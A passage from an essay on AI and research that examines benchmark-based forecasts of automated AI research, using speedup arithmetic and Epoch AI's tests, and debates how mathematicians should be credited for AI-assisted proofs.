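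### Forecasts from benchmarks

Forecasts of very fast AI progress often assume that agents will soon do AI research, and much of the evidence comes from automatically scored tasks. Suppose a model speeds up four-fifths of a research project tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the model did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. A benchmark can measure how quickly the measurable work is speeding up, but not how large the remaining share is. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of leading AI development depends on open-ended research.

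Epoch AI tried to measure the gap by testing models on its staff's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. They point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

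Extrapolating from these failures would be just as wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their paper that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

It might also become easier to train models for open-ended research. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, automatic reviewers correctly kept rejecting the agent's two papers. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

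### Who gets the credit?

Guo proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even parts the author did by hand. Authors would get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result. Because nobody can reliably detect AI use from a paper's style, he would apply the same baseline to every paper. Authors would also disclose what they used AI for, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof.

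Under this rule, a mathematician who spent ten hours on a lemma that a model could prove would get no more credit for it than one who delegated it. Cheng's matroid paper shows how severe this could be. He proved his theorem himself, and a few weeks later Danus had reproduced the proof. Under the rule, he would get credit for choosing the problem and taking responsibility for the result, but little for the argument.

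It is also unclear what counts as a standard tool. Danus needed five days for Cheng's theorem, and GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove it, so the answer depends on the system and the budget. It also depends on the date, because a proof that no model could find in March may be routine by August. Once a paper is public, a model may reproduce the argument because it has read the paper, as three systems did with Schwartz's proof about Möbius bands. A fair test would have to use models from the time of submission, without access to the paper.

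Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, objects to judging mathematicians by what machines can't do. He argues that papers certify that their authors practised mathematics and came to understand something completely, and that writing the argument helps form that understanding. He suggests replacing authorship with co-ownership, which any mathematician could claim, even after publication, by showing the understanding expected of an author. Testing such claims would take a lot of time, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course.

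Liu also values understanding but accepts the use of AI. He ranks people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others above those who obtained it, and both far above those who built the tools. Weinreich doubts that explaining deserves so much credit, because models can explain too. Terence Tao disclosed that his published explanation of the AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomial maps, reported AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares such a role to that of a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

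If Weinreich is right about how understanding forms, the delegation calculation overstates the time saved, because some of the ten hours spent proving a lemma also prepare the researcher for her next problem. Delegating the familiar lemma no longer saves time overall if that preparation would save her about seven hours or more later.
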